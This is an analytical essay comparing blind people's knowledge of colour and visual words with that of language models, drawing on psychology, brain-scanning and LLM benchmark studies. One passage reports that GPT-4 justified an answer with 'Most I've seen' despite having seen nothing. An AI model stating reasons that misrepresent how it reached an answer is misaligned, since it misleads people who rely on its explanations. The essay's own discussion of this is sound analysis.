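A person can know what sort of colour pink is without knowing that pigs and flamingos are both pink. Psychologists including Gloria Marmor (1978), Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992), and Armin Saysani and colleagues (2018) have asked blind people how similar colours are. The animal paper summarises these studies as showing that blind adults know that warm colours such as red and orange are similar to each other and different from cool ones such as blue and green. According to *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*, they also know that colours form a circle, in which purple leads back to red. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) reports that vectors made from text partly reproduce the layout of colours that people perceive.

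A colour circle has the same weakness as the scale from glimmer to blaze, but to a greater degree. If the colours were evenly spaced, someone could shift every colour name one place round the circle and still give exactly the same similarity ratings. Only links to something other than colours, such as the link between red and heat, can fix which name goes with which colour.

In a 2021 study, Saysani's group asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, all New Zealanders, to rate nine colour words on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe, and calm to angry. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, re-analysed the answers and added answers from 130 sighted American students. Blind people agreed with each other less than sighted people did (intraclass correlations of 0.35 and 0.49). But the two groups' average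 answers were very similar, and both thought of red as hot and aggressive and of white as clean.

Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

How could text teach anyone that blue is cold? Van Paridon and Lupyan trained fastText on American fiction and placed each colour on each scale by a simple calculation. They subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot", which gives a direction running from cold to hot, and took the cosine between that direction and the colour's vector. An invented example with two context words shows how it works:

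| | near "fire" | near "ice" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 6 |
| red | 5 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 4 |

Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (5, −5). The cosine of this vector with "red" is 20 / (7.07 × 5.10) = 0.55, and with "blue" it is −15 / (7.07 × 4.12) = −0.51. Red is therefore on the hot side and blue on the cold side, although no sentence in the table contains both a colour and a temperature. Colour and temperature words are connected because both occur with "fire" and "ice".

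With the real vectors, these positions predicted people's answers. When the position was one standard deviation higher, ratings were 0.40 standard deviations higher among sighted people and 0.33 higher among blind people. If blind people relied more on word patterns than sighted people do, the association should have been stronger for them. However, the interval around the blind figure is wide (0.24 to 0.41), and noisier ratings are harder to predict.

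The researchers then deleted some sentences and retrained the model to find out which ones it had learned from. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the scale words, such as "the fire was red hot", removed 1% of the text and made no real difference. They also asked 100 other students for a word that goes with each pairing, such as "ice" for cold and blue. Deleting every sentence with one of the 242 most common answers removed 31% of the text and weakened the predictions substantially. Deleting the words closest in meaning to the colours and the scale words removed 80% of the text but weakened the predictions less, so the students' words mattered more than the amount of text.

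Tracking the training sentence by sentence led to the same conclusion. Of the thousand sentences that moved "blue" most towards its final position between hot and cold, 447 contained "cold" and 303 contained "blue", but only a few contained more than one of the key words. One of the most influential described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine.

This result narrows the dispute, because both accounts let a learner reach facts that nobody needed to state. A model with no reasoning step gets from "blue" to "cold" through "ice", and in the account of Kim and colleagues, a blind person gets from "crow" to "feathers" through "bird". The accounts differ in which properties carry over. If learners rely on closeness between words, they will tend to extend any property of one bird to the others, including a colour such as pink. People know that feathers carry over from one bird to the next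 and that colour mostly doesn't. Blind participants largely sorted the animals accordingly, since their colour piles matched the animals' kinds much less closely than their shape piles did.

Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan published a further study, *Learning about color from language*, in 2025. It used ChatGPT and other computational tools to study word embeddings, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *'Red is hot' and 'blue is cold' even for people born blind*.

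### Why things have their colours

Bananas are a common test of blind people's colour knowledge, and the results vary. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study that Gleitman co-wrote, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Even those who knew that bananas are yellow did not treat the colour as a similarity between bananas and lemons.

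Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a study in which Kim, Bedny and others tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people on 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are usually yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But the groups agreed when asked whether two objects of the same type were likely to be the same colour. Both expected two strawberries to match, and also two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose. Neither group expected two books to match. A blind person could therefore be unsure what colour bananas are and still be confident that two bananas would match.

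The two groups also gave similar reasons. Asked why a carrot is orange, about a third of each group said it just is, and about as many pointed to a natural process. For objects like stop signs, about half of the explanations in each group were about convention, and a quarter were about making the object easy to see.

The part of the experiment most useful for settling the dispute used invented objects. Participants imagined finding an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with green gems called "Enly" that provided power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" that sprayed odourless chemicals at home. They judged how likely the next Enly or Kanpa was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, and both groups expected colour to be more consistent among natural objects and among objects whose colour has a use.

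Unlike the common verbs in the 2019 ratings, "Enly" has no history of use, so a model like word2vec has no data on it. Participants had to work out from one description what sort of thing an Enly was, then apply what they knew about that sort of thing. This counts against the simplest word-pattern account of what blind people do, but not against models that process whole sentences, which can also handle new words.

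### How many colours a fairy tale book has

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and a language model how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects formed 30 pairs of similar shape, and in each pair one object had a reason to be colourful. For instance, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. People don't usually memorise how many colours a painkiller has, so stored descriptions should be of little use.

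There were 19 people blind from birth, 19 sighted people, and a reference group of 40 more sighted people. The language model was a version of GPT-4 that takes only text as input, though it is less clear that OpenAI trained it only on text. The researchers correlated the answers for all the objects, and then the differences within pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book got than the manual:

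| Agreement between | All 60 objects | Differences within 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The first column averages individual people's correlations and the second compares group averages, so values can be compared within a column but not between columns. Blind people agreed well with the sighted reference group, though significantly less than other sighted people did (p = 0.005). Both groups gave more colours to the objects that had a reason to be colourful, and by about the same margin.

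Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out how many colours an object has from what its maker wanted. A separate group had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job, and these ratings correlated with blind people's answers at 0.82. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because the ratings also correlated at 0.84 with the answers of sighted people, who could have been remembering objects they had seen, such as books. Objects that benefit from having many colours usually have them, so the answers of anyone who knows the right ones will correlate highly with the ratings, however they learned them.

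The participants' explanations are more informative. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said such books are for children and colours catch a child's attention. Another blind participant thought a manual would have one colour so that it would be easy to find among other booklets, which doesn't sound like anything a sighted person would have told them.

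But explanations can mislead too. GPT-4 began its reason for the colours of the manual with "Most I've seen", though it had seen none and was presumably following the way sighted people explain such things. If a model's stated reason can have so little to do with how it reached its answer, we should be a little careful with people's reasons as well, particularly when the experimenter asks for them afterwards.

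In the newer evidence from GPT-4, the model's answers across all the objects were equally similar to those of blind and sighted people, but the two groups were more similar to each other. Part of this gap may come from the method. The researchers compared each person with the average of 40 sighted people and then with a single model, and averaging smooths out quirks that remain in a single model's answers. On the differences within pairs, however, GPT-4 resembled blind people and hardly resembled sighted people.

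The difference between 0.60 and 0.23 is based on only 30 pairs, but chance is not the most likely explanation. Williams's test, which Giraud and colleagues had used for comparisons of this kind, gives a p-value of about 0.02, though this is one contrast among many in the paper. One odd item may have widened the gap. GPT-4 gave tape for scrapbooking a number of colours 4.75 standard deviations above its average, while sighted people put it below theirs. In a ranking of 30, one pair at opposite ends of the two orders lowers rho by 0.19, about half of the gap.

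If the contrast is real, it would be natural to read it as support for Lewis's side, since two learners who depend on language came out alike. Hauptman and colleagues read it differently, and think that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. A calculation like the one for the light verbs bears them out. Removing what GPT-4 predicts from both groups' differences leaves a correlation between blind and sighted people of

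(0.51 − 0.60 × 0.23) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.23²)) = 0.48

which is almost as high as the original 0.51. So what blind people share with GPT-4 is mostly not what they share with sighted people. Blind people know something about colourful objects that sighted people also know and that GPT-4's answers don't reflect. (Random variation in GPT-4's answers would make the remaining correlation look larger than it should, so 0.48 is probably too high.)

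Particular colours show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, as a sighted person would, whereas half of the blind participants in the earlier studies did not give yellow for bananas. Hauptman and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a large model has read vastly more text than anyone hears and can store isolated facts that people forget. They add that Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan found smaller language models making the mistake one would expect from the subtitle counts, such as naming green for bananas because people mention green ones. Blind people mostly avoid that mistake, despite having far less language to learn from.

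This may explain why blind speakers did so well on the verbs. The difference between peeking and staring follows from what the person looking wants, and whether a light flashes or glows depends largely on its source. These distinctions can be inferred, so they are more like the number of colours in a fairy tale book than the yellow of a banana. Blind speakers should then do worst on visual verbs that differ only in how things look. The 2,041 pairs in the 2019 study may include some of these, but a correlation over a whole class of verbs would hardly reflect them.

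## Language models compared with people on sensory questions

Word2vec and GloVe give "stroke" the same vector in every sentence. A large language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but many layers of calculation then adjust each vector using the vectors of the surrounding words (in most models, only the words before it). By the last layers, "stroke" in "she bent down to stroke the cat" has a different vector from "stroke" in "he was recovering from a stroke". This should remove much of the ambiguity that probably hurt GloVe's results on touch verbs.

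Instead of relying on cosines, experimenters can also give a language model the same instructions they give human raters and ask it to answer with a number from 1 to 7. Its answers may reveal information that cosines don't capture. But researchers publish human ratings online, so the model's training text may have included the ratings that experimenters compare it with.

### Glancing and staring

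The obvious test would be to have a language model rate the 2,041 verb pairs. The closest study comes from Bedny's laboratory. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked blind adults, sighted adults and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how likely a person would be to see or hear something. The scenarios varied the person's distance from the thing (next to it, across the street or a block away), how long the person perceived it (a glance or a stare, for example), and features of the thing itself, such as its size.

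Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's answers also depended on size, distance and duration much as people's did. Similarity ratings don't test this, because someone could know that "glance" and "stare" are far apart in meaning without knowing that a glance from a block away won't reveal anything small.

However, both models underestimated how well people can see and hear, and a rank correlation doesn't measure that kind of error. Suppose people put the chance of spotting something at 90%, 60% and 30% for the three distances, and a model puts it at 60%, 40% and 10%. The order is the same, so rho is 1, but the model's estimate is too low at every distance. The models may underestimate because people write more often that a sign was too far away to read than that they could read it, much as film characters mention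 white elephants more often than gray ones. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the models should underestimate most for things that are very easy to see.

*Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, an earlier experiment with people, found that blind people's judgments about what an observer would see depended more on how long the observer looked, while sighted people's depended more on how far away the observer was. Musz, Silverman and Bedny conclude that people can learn from language which factors matter, and that their own experience determines how much weight they give each one.

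Groups can differ like this and still agree closely. For example, people might rank four cases, in which the observer is near or far and the look is long or short. Everyone ranks near-and-long first and far-and-short last. People who give more weight to distance put near-and-short second, while those who give more weight to duration put far-and-long second. The two rankings still have a rank correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A more informative test than a correlation would therefore be to measure how much weight a model's answers give to distance and to duration, and compare these weights with those of blind and sighted people. If the model's weights matched the blind group's, that would suggest that the blind group's weights come from language.

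Keil, Wilson and Bedny proposed that blind and sighted people both use an intuitive theory of vision to understand what others see. The variables in this theory are distance, looking time and the size of the detail. A person with such a theory could answer questions about scenes that nobody had described to them.

### Tones, colours and tastes as text

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of sounds, colours and tastes from text alone. They described each tone by its frequency and each colour by its hex code, the six-character code used for colours on web pages. They averaged ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human ratings. Four of the six kinds of stimulus involve hearing.

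| Stimuli | Best correlation with people | Model | Agreement between two halves of the human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 | |
| Colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 | |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 | |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 | |

The last column is filled only for the two sets of ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected themselves. Those ratings were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. On both sets, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other.

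People hear tones an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' ratings also jumped at the octave. A model can produce this result without hearing anything, because an octave is a doubling of frequency, which it can find by dividing two numbers, and books about music explain that octaves sound alike. GPT-4 mentioned the octave in 10 of its 13 explanations of ratings for pairs with this ratio. When Marjieh and colleagues shifted every frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard note, GPT-4's correlation with people rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95. GPT-4 was therefore not simply looking up notes in a table, but the division works equally well on the shifted numbers. Text evidently contains a good theory of pitch, but no similar arithmetic is available for comparing "glimmer" with "sparkle".

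The colour tests are closer to the questions psychologists have asked blind people. When GPT-4 was given colour names instead of codes, the correlation was 0.79. With pictures of the colours it was 0.77, no better than with names. With only the words that people associated with each colour, it was still 0.53. Van Paridon and Lupyan found the same kind of indirect association in word vectors, where "red" ends up near "hot" because both words occur near "fire".

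Similarity ratings can't detect a speaker who has shifted every colour name one place round the colour circle, but a naming task can, because that speaker would call the code for red "orange". Marjieh and colleagues gave the models codes for 330 colours and had them choose a name for each from a list of 15. GPT-4's choices resembled those of English speakers, though less closely than two groups of English speakers resembled each other. For instance, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most common choice for 46 of the colours, but English speakers' most common choice for only 15.

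Web pages list hex codes next to colour names, and a screen turns each code into light. Most sensory words have no comparable link in text to the things they describe. GPT-4 named colours less well when the researchers gave it the same colours in other numerical notations, which suggests that it relied partly on having seen hex codes and names together.

### Rating words one sense at a time

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered far more of the vocabulary, about 4,442 English words. They collected ratings from four 2023 models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and compared them with two published sets of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms cover seven properties that don't refer to any particular sense, such as how exciting or how concrete a word's meaning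 is. The Lancaster Norms record how much people experience something through each of six senses (the usual five and the sense of what is going on inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, they include ratings of how much people experience "flower" by smelling and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

People disagree a lot about such questions, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual raters. They checked whether the model agreed with a person less than two people agree with each other. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

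| | No particular sense | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The bottom row supports the paper's conclusion that text gives models much of the meaning that doesn't depend on the body and little of the rest. But every success on senses and actions came from GPT-4, so the totals depend heavily on which models the researchers included.

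Agreement between individual raters is also an easier standard than the human ceiling. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, a model that reproduced the average ratings exactly would correlate with each person's at √0.5, or 0.71, but a model would need only 0.5 to match the agreement between the two people. This makes the failures of the three weaker models more striking and GPT-4's successes less impressive.

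GPT-4 also did not always match people more closely on non-sensory properties than on sensory and motor ones. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, compared with 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

The models and the people were asked slightly different questions. The original wording, "to what extent do you experience", produced replies that a model has no body, so the researchers asked the models about human beings instead. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives a reason to think the wording matters. Blind and sighted people gave similar ratings when asked how people experience objects. But when other researchers asked deaf people about their own experience, the deaf people rated words as less connected with hearing than hearing people did. The change of wording probably matters less for raters with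 all their senses.

### Newer models

Xu and colleagues tested models that are now about three years old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) ran a similar test on 21 models, including some from early 2026. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 properties, including five about the senses (colour, visual form, sound, touch, and taste or smell) and one about one's own movement. The table shows the correlations between some of the models' ratings and human ratings.

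| Model | Input | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | text and images | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | text and images | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | text and images | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | text only | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | text only | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text only | −0.16 | 0.53 |

The human ceiling, averaged over all 14 properties, is about 0.87. The best models have thus closed the gap that Xu and colleagues found for the senses, and a small text-only model, Qwen3 8B, has nearly done so. The gap for movement remains, and larger models don't reliably do better on it. Xu and colleagues had suggested that such a gap could arise because people may seldom describe movements in words, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. But the new test has only one property for movement,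 so an odd question could explain some of the low scores.

Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, and neither was trained on images, yet one model's sensory judgments closely match people's and the other's don't match at all. The difference probably comes from their training text and training methods. A model's failure on a sensory question isn't good evidence that text lacks the answer.

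The human ratings in this test have been public since 2017, so they may have been in some models' training text. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the pattern, because it should have raised the scores for movement as much as those for the senses.

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models list properties and associations for a word, as people do in a common psychological task, and sorted the answers into categories. They compared the mix of categories for each word with the human mix. For abstract words such as "justice", no model correlated with people at more than 0.38, although two groups of people would correlate with each other at more than 0.9. For concrete words, the best model reached 0.53, against a human ceiling of 0.92. For abstract words, the models listed many more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings. Asking for more properties per word, or pooling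 the answers of all 21 models, hardly helped.

The models match people much more closely in their ratings than in their lists, but the lists only include what the models mention unprompted. Similarly, blind and sighted speakers rate verbs of motion alike, but blind speakers talk more about the path when they describe a movement. So a list that differs from people's doesn't show that a model lacks the information, and the ratings show that the larger models have much of it.

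### What OpenAI trained GPT-4 on

Much of the evidence from 2023 to 2025 depends on GPT-4, and researchers disagree about whether it was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues, who had GPT-4 estimate how many colours objects have, describe it as trained exclusively on text. LNU and colleagues likewise describe language models as "trained on text only". Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model that also learned from images, as do Marjieh and colleagues.

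Xu and Marjieh are right that GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the version of GPT-4 that accepts images went through the same training process as GPT-4, which began with predicting the next word in "a large dataset of text and image data". The confusion may have arisen because the version that Hauptman and colleagues used accepts only text, but a model can learn from images in training even if its users can't send it any.

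GPT-4's answers therefore can't show what a learner could get from text alone, which weakens the support for two claims. Hauptman and colleagues used GPT-4 to show that language contains information about how colourful objects are. That may well be true, but GPT-4 could have got some of this information from pictures of fairy tale books. LNU and colleagues reported human-like effects of size, distance and duration for GPT-4, but this doesn't show that text is enough to learn them. They also found that GPT-3.5's answers correlated highly with people's, which is better evidence because OpenAI pretrained that model only on text.

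Most of Marjieh and colleagues' findings still hold. They wanted a lower limit on how much can be learned about perception from text, and GPT-3.5 gave the best results for loudness, taste and timbre. Its correlation for pitch was also 0.89 in the test with shifted frequencies. GPT-3.5 is not a perfect test of learning from text alone, because OpenAI also trained it on ratings of its answers by people who could see and hear. Xu and colleagues argue that this later training changes a model too little to affect their results.

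Researchers cannot currently run this test on the strongest models because, as Chlapanis and colleagues point out, developers train those models on several media from the start and don't release text-only counterparts. Claims about text alone must therefore rely on open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Even these may have learned from text written by image-trained models, since so much of it is now online.

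### What training on images adds

Xu and colleagues concluded that training on images affects how a model handles words. If they are right, the mistake about GPT-4 matters more. For each of their 18 properties, they measured how much closer GPT-4 was to people than GPT-3.5 was, and how strongly people's ratings of that property correlate with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily something can be imagined and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was larger for properties that correlated more strongly with sight, and this correlation explained 70% of the variation in the gains. For Google's models, it explained 26%.

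However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and some of the paper's other figures are hard to explain by images. Measured against individual raters, the biggest improvement was for taste, which images are unlikely to have taught GPT-4. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was 0.05 below. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, performs comparably to GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the average of the other models by 0.15 for colours, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste, and suggest that better training on text was responsible. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings of words were significantly closer to people's than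 those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI built to handle sound as well as images.

A better test is to compare models that differ mainly in whether their developers added images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several pairs of open models this way. One task used 349 triples of sensory adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model got a point if its vector for "small" was closer to "little" than to "big", so guessing would score 50%. The models trained on images did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse. The highest score, 72%, went to BERT, a text-only model from 2018. Word2vec got 68%, and Qwen2-7B, a much newer language model, got 63%.

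The size scores probably don't show that word2vec captures size better than Qwen2-7B. The task depends on telling synonyms from opposites, a known weakness of vectors learned from which words appear near each other. The language models' vectors also came from the last layer, which in a model like Qwen2 is used to predict the next word, and that word need not resemble the current one. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what the models would answer if asked.

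The other task consisted of 1,400 multiple-choice sensory questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. People got 86% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 69%. In each of the four pairs of large models, the one with image training scored higher, but only by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues call this no clear advantage, but there may be a small one, since all four differences are in the same direction.

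Nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions. Many of those questions were about shapes, for instance which way the opening of a "7" faces after someone rotates it. Unlike questions about bitter foods, these require working out a result step by step, so the low scores may not mean that the models failed to learn about sight from text.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, tried to explain why images help so little. They distinguish weak multimodality, in which a model can answer questions about a picture, from strong multimodality, in which learning from pictures also improves how it handles text. They test models with a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and ask how many of each there are. This is much easier for a model that sees the finished drawing. A model given only the program has to work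 out from the coordinates which lines belong together and at what angles they meet.

Singh and colleagues compared two image-trained models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models they were built from. The image-trained models did well on the drawings but no better than the text-only models on the programs, and their internal vectors contained no more information about the shapes. The researchers then trained a copy of an image-trained model to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors the original produced from the drawing. This training did not include counting, but the copy got better at it, even on drawings with more shapes than it had trained on. The usual way of adding images therefore changes little about how a model handles text, although other methods can change it.

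It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-4, because OpenAI says it pretrained GPT-4 on both text and images, whereas the developers of Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral added images to a finished language model. *The Grounding Gap* also found no sign of a benefit from image training. Qwen3 8B agreed with people's ratings better than its counterpart with image training did (0.70 versus 0.52, averaged over all 14 properties), though the two models may differ in other ways. According to *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), some studies found that models with image training match brain recordings better, and others found that language-only models do.

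### Telling a text-only model to "see"

If images add little, the information these models have about how things look must come mostly from text. Wang and colleagues tried to bring out more of it by changing the prompt. They gave Qwen3, a model trained only on text, captions of images from Wikipedia and had it continue each one for about a hundred words. In some prompts they told it to imagine seeing what the caption described, in some to imagine hearing it, and in the rest they gave neither instruction.

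The researchers averaged the language model's internal vectors over each continuation and found the captions closest to it. They did the same for the images with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. A caption's score is the share of its ten nearest captions whose images are also among the ten nearest to its own image, so three matches give a score of 0.3. The average score over about a thousand captions was higher when the prompt told the language model to see and lower when it told it to hear. The effect was reversed when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with a model trained only on sounds.

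One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat it, and the nearest captions included ones for a lizard species in Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, omelette, sauce and toppings, and the nearest captions were for other foods.

The cues raised the scores only when the model wrote a continuation with details that suited the particular dish. When the researchers took the vectors from the prompt and caption alone, before the model had written anything, the cues lowered the scores. Removing sensory words from the continuations also lowered the scores, as did adding random visual words to the captions.

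The cue changes what the model writes about, and the vectors change with it. I would not call this perception, despite the paper's title, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. But Qwen3 needed a good deal of accurate knowledge about how things look to write the right details, and it got that knowledge from text. A blind person who describes a crow's feathers and beak is in a similar position.

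The practical benefit was small. Another version of Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about images from written captions, and its score rose from 64.8 to 67.1 when the prompt told it to imagine seeing the scene. The prompt didn't help with questions that required calculation or translation. Chlapanis and colleagues tried a related prompt in their listing task, telling models to recall moments when they had personally experienced a word such as "justice". Agreement with people fell for all three models, from 0.26 to 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling a model to imagine an experience probably helps only when the text describes something with a definite look or sound.

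## What blind speakers have that text-only models lack

A blind person who has never seen a crow may have held a pigeon, heard wings flap and run a feather through her fingers, but a text-only model has had no such experiences. Anyone who uses blind speakers as evidence about such models therefore has to answer the objection that blind people may understand visual verbs by analogy with their other senses. A peek is a brief look, and a blind person knows what it is to touch something briefly or to catch a few words through a door. A flashing light comes and goes, as does the beep of an alarm she has heard. If blind speakers learned "peek" and "flash" in this way, their knowledge would show that people can learn these verbs without sight, but it would be little evidence about a learner with no senses at all.

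Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, mocked critics who treated her sense of touch as second-hand, "as though our friends felt the sun for us". Hauptman and colleagues quote this 1908 passage at the start of their brain-scanning study. Keller knew the sun by its warmth. A text-only model can be trained on descriptions of that warmth but cannot feel it.

If the objection is right, blind and sighted people should agree most about words for things that blind people can feel or hear. Blind people should also think of seeing as something like touching or hearing. Researchers have tested both predictions.

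### Agreement where no other sense helps

In the scanning study, blind and sighted people's similarity ratings agreed closely for verbs and places, and less for animals. The finer categories are more useful here because they differ in how much blind people can perceive of what the words describe. The agreement figures are rank correlations between the average ratings of the 19 blind and 19 sighted people whose button presses the scanner equipment recorded properly.

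| Words | Example | Can blind people perceive it? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth actions | lick | yes, by doing it | 0.93 |
| Places | barn | yes, by walking around in it | 0.86 |
| Giving off light | sparkle | no, or barely | 0.85 |
| Mammals | giraffe | some, by touch or sound | 0.68 |
| Birds | owl | some, mostly by sound | 0.60 |

Blind and sighted speakers' agreement on verbs about light is close to their agreement on places, and well above their agreement on birds, which blind people can at least hear. If agreement depended on help from other senses, it should be lowest for verbs about light.

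Hauptman and colleagues explain the order by how much there is to learn. Light verbs are easy to pick up from language because they differ mainly in how strong the light is and whether it comes and goes. Birds differ in shape, size and colour in ways that seem arbitrary, and a city dweller may know no difference between a sparrow and a finch except their looks.

This explanation only partly answers the objection, because sounds also vary in strength and come and go. The researchers reply that they can't see what in touch or hearing would tell a blind person that shining is more like glowing than like flashing. They are right that hearing alone wouldn't tell her, but hearing could make the difference easy to grasp once somebody had explained it.

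### Verbs in the brain

The left middle temporal gyrus, a region of the brain, is more active when people hear verbs such as "kick" than when they hear names of objects. It lies near areas that respond to visible movement, and some researchers took this to mean that it stores images of movement, which people reactivate to understand the verb. People who have never seen have no such images. For *Typical Neural Representations of Action Verbs Develop without Vision* (2012), Bedny, Caramazza and colleagues scanned 10 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people while they judged how closely pairs of words were related.

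The region had the same position, size and pattern of response in both groups. This similarity alone doesn't rule out that the region stores seen movement in sighted people and heard or felt movement in blind people, but its responses to different words are evidence against that. It responded more strongly to verbs of thought than to verbs of action or names of animals. A store of movement images should respond more strongly to actions and animals, because they involve movement and thoughts don't.

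The region therefore seems to hold something more abstract about verbs, perhaps the kinds of event they describe or their grammar. Blind people may still use sensory knowledge elsewhere in the brain. The same scans showed a small effect in the left parietal lobe, where an area that responds to both seen and heard movement was more active for words associated with a lot of movement. The effect was about the same size in blind and sighted people.

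*Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger hint that blind people draw on non-visual movement. The researchers scanned 20 blind and 20 sighted people as they heard nouns and verbs and turned them from singular to plural. They then tested whether a computer program could tell from activity in one brain area, V5/MT, whether a person had been hearing nouns or verbs. V5/MT responds to visible movement in sighted people and is unusually sensitive to moving sounds in blind people.

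For concrete words, the program was right 55.9% of the time in blind people, where guessing would give 50%. It did no better than chance with abstract or invented words, although these were just as recognisable as nouns or verbs. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that the area registers how much movement a word suggests. The effect is small and may not be specific to blind people, since the program was right 53% of the time in sighted people, or 54.1% after the researchers removed an outlier. Still, this is the kind of contribution from the body that the objection describes, and text-only models have no equivalent.

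Blind people can learn about movement without sight, since they run, throw things and hear cars pass. Verbs about light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", test the objection more severely, which is why Hauptman and colleagues repeated the experiment with them. In both blind and sighted people, the left middle temporal region responded more to these verbs than to nouns, and the size of the response did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also trained a program to tell from the activity pattern there whether a person was hearing about light, sounds, hand actions or mouth actions. It did better than chance, and about equally well in both groups.

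One of these results counts against the idea that blind people understand light through sound. If they did, light verbs and sound verbs should produce patterns that are hard to tell apart in blind people. But the program could distinguish them in blind people (p = 0.007), though not in sighted people (p = 0.65). The study didn't test whether this difference between the groups is reliable, so it doesn't show that blind people separate light from sound more sharply than sighted people do.

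Another of the study's results is weaker evidence than it seems. The tables of the program's guesses for the two groups had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.03), which the researchers read as a shared way of organising the verbs. But the calculation seems to include the four cells for correct guesses along with the twelve for mistakes. A program that beats chance in both groups will have high numbers in the same four cells of both tables, which produces a positive correlation even if its mistakes in the two groups have nothing in common.

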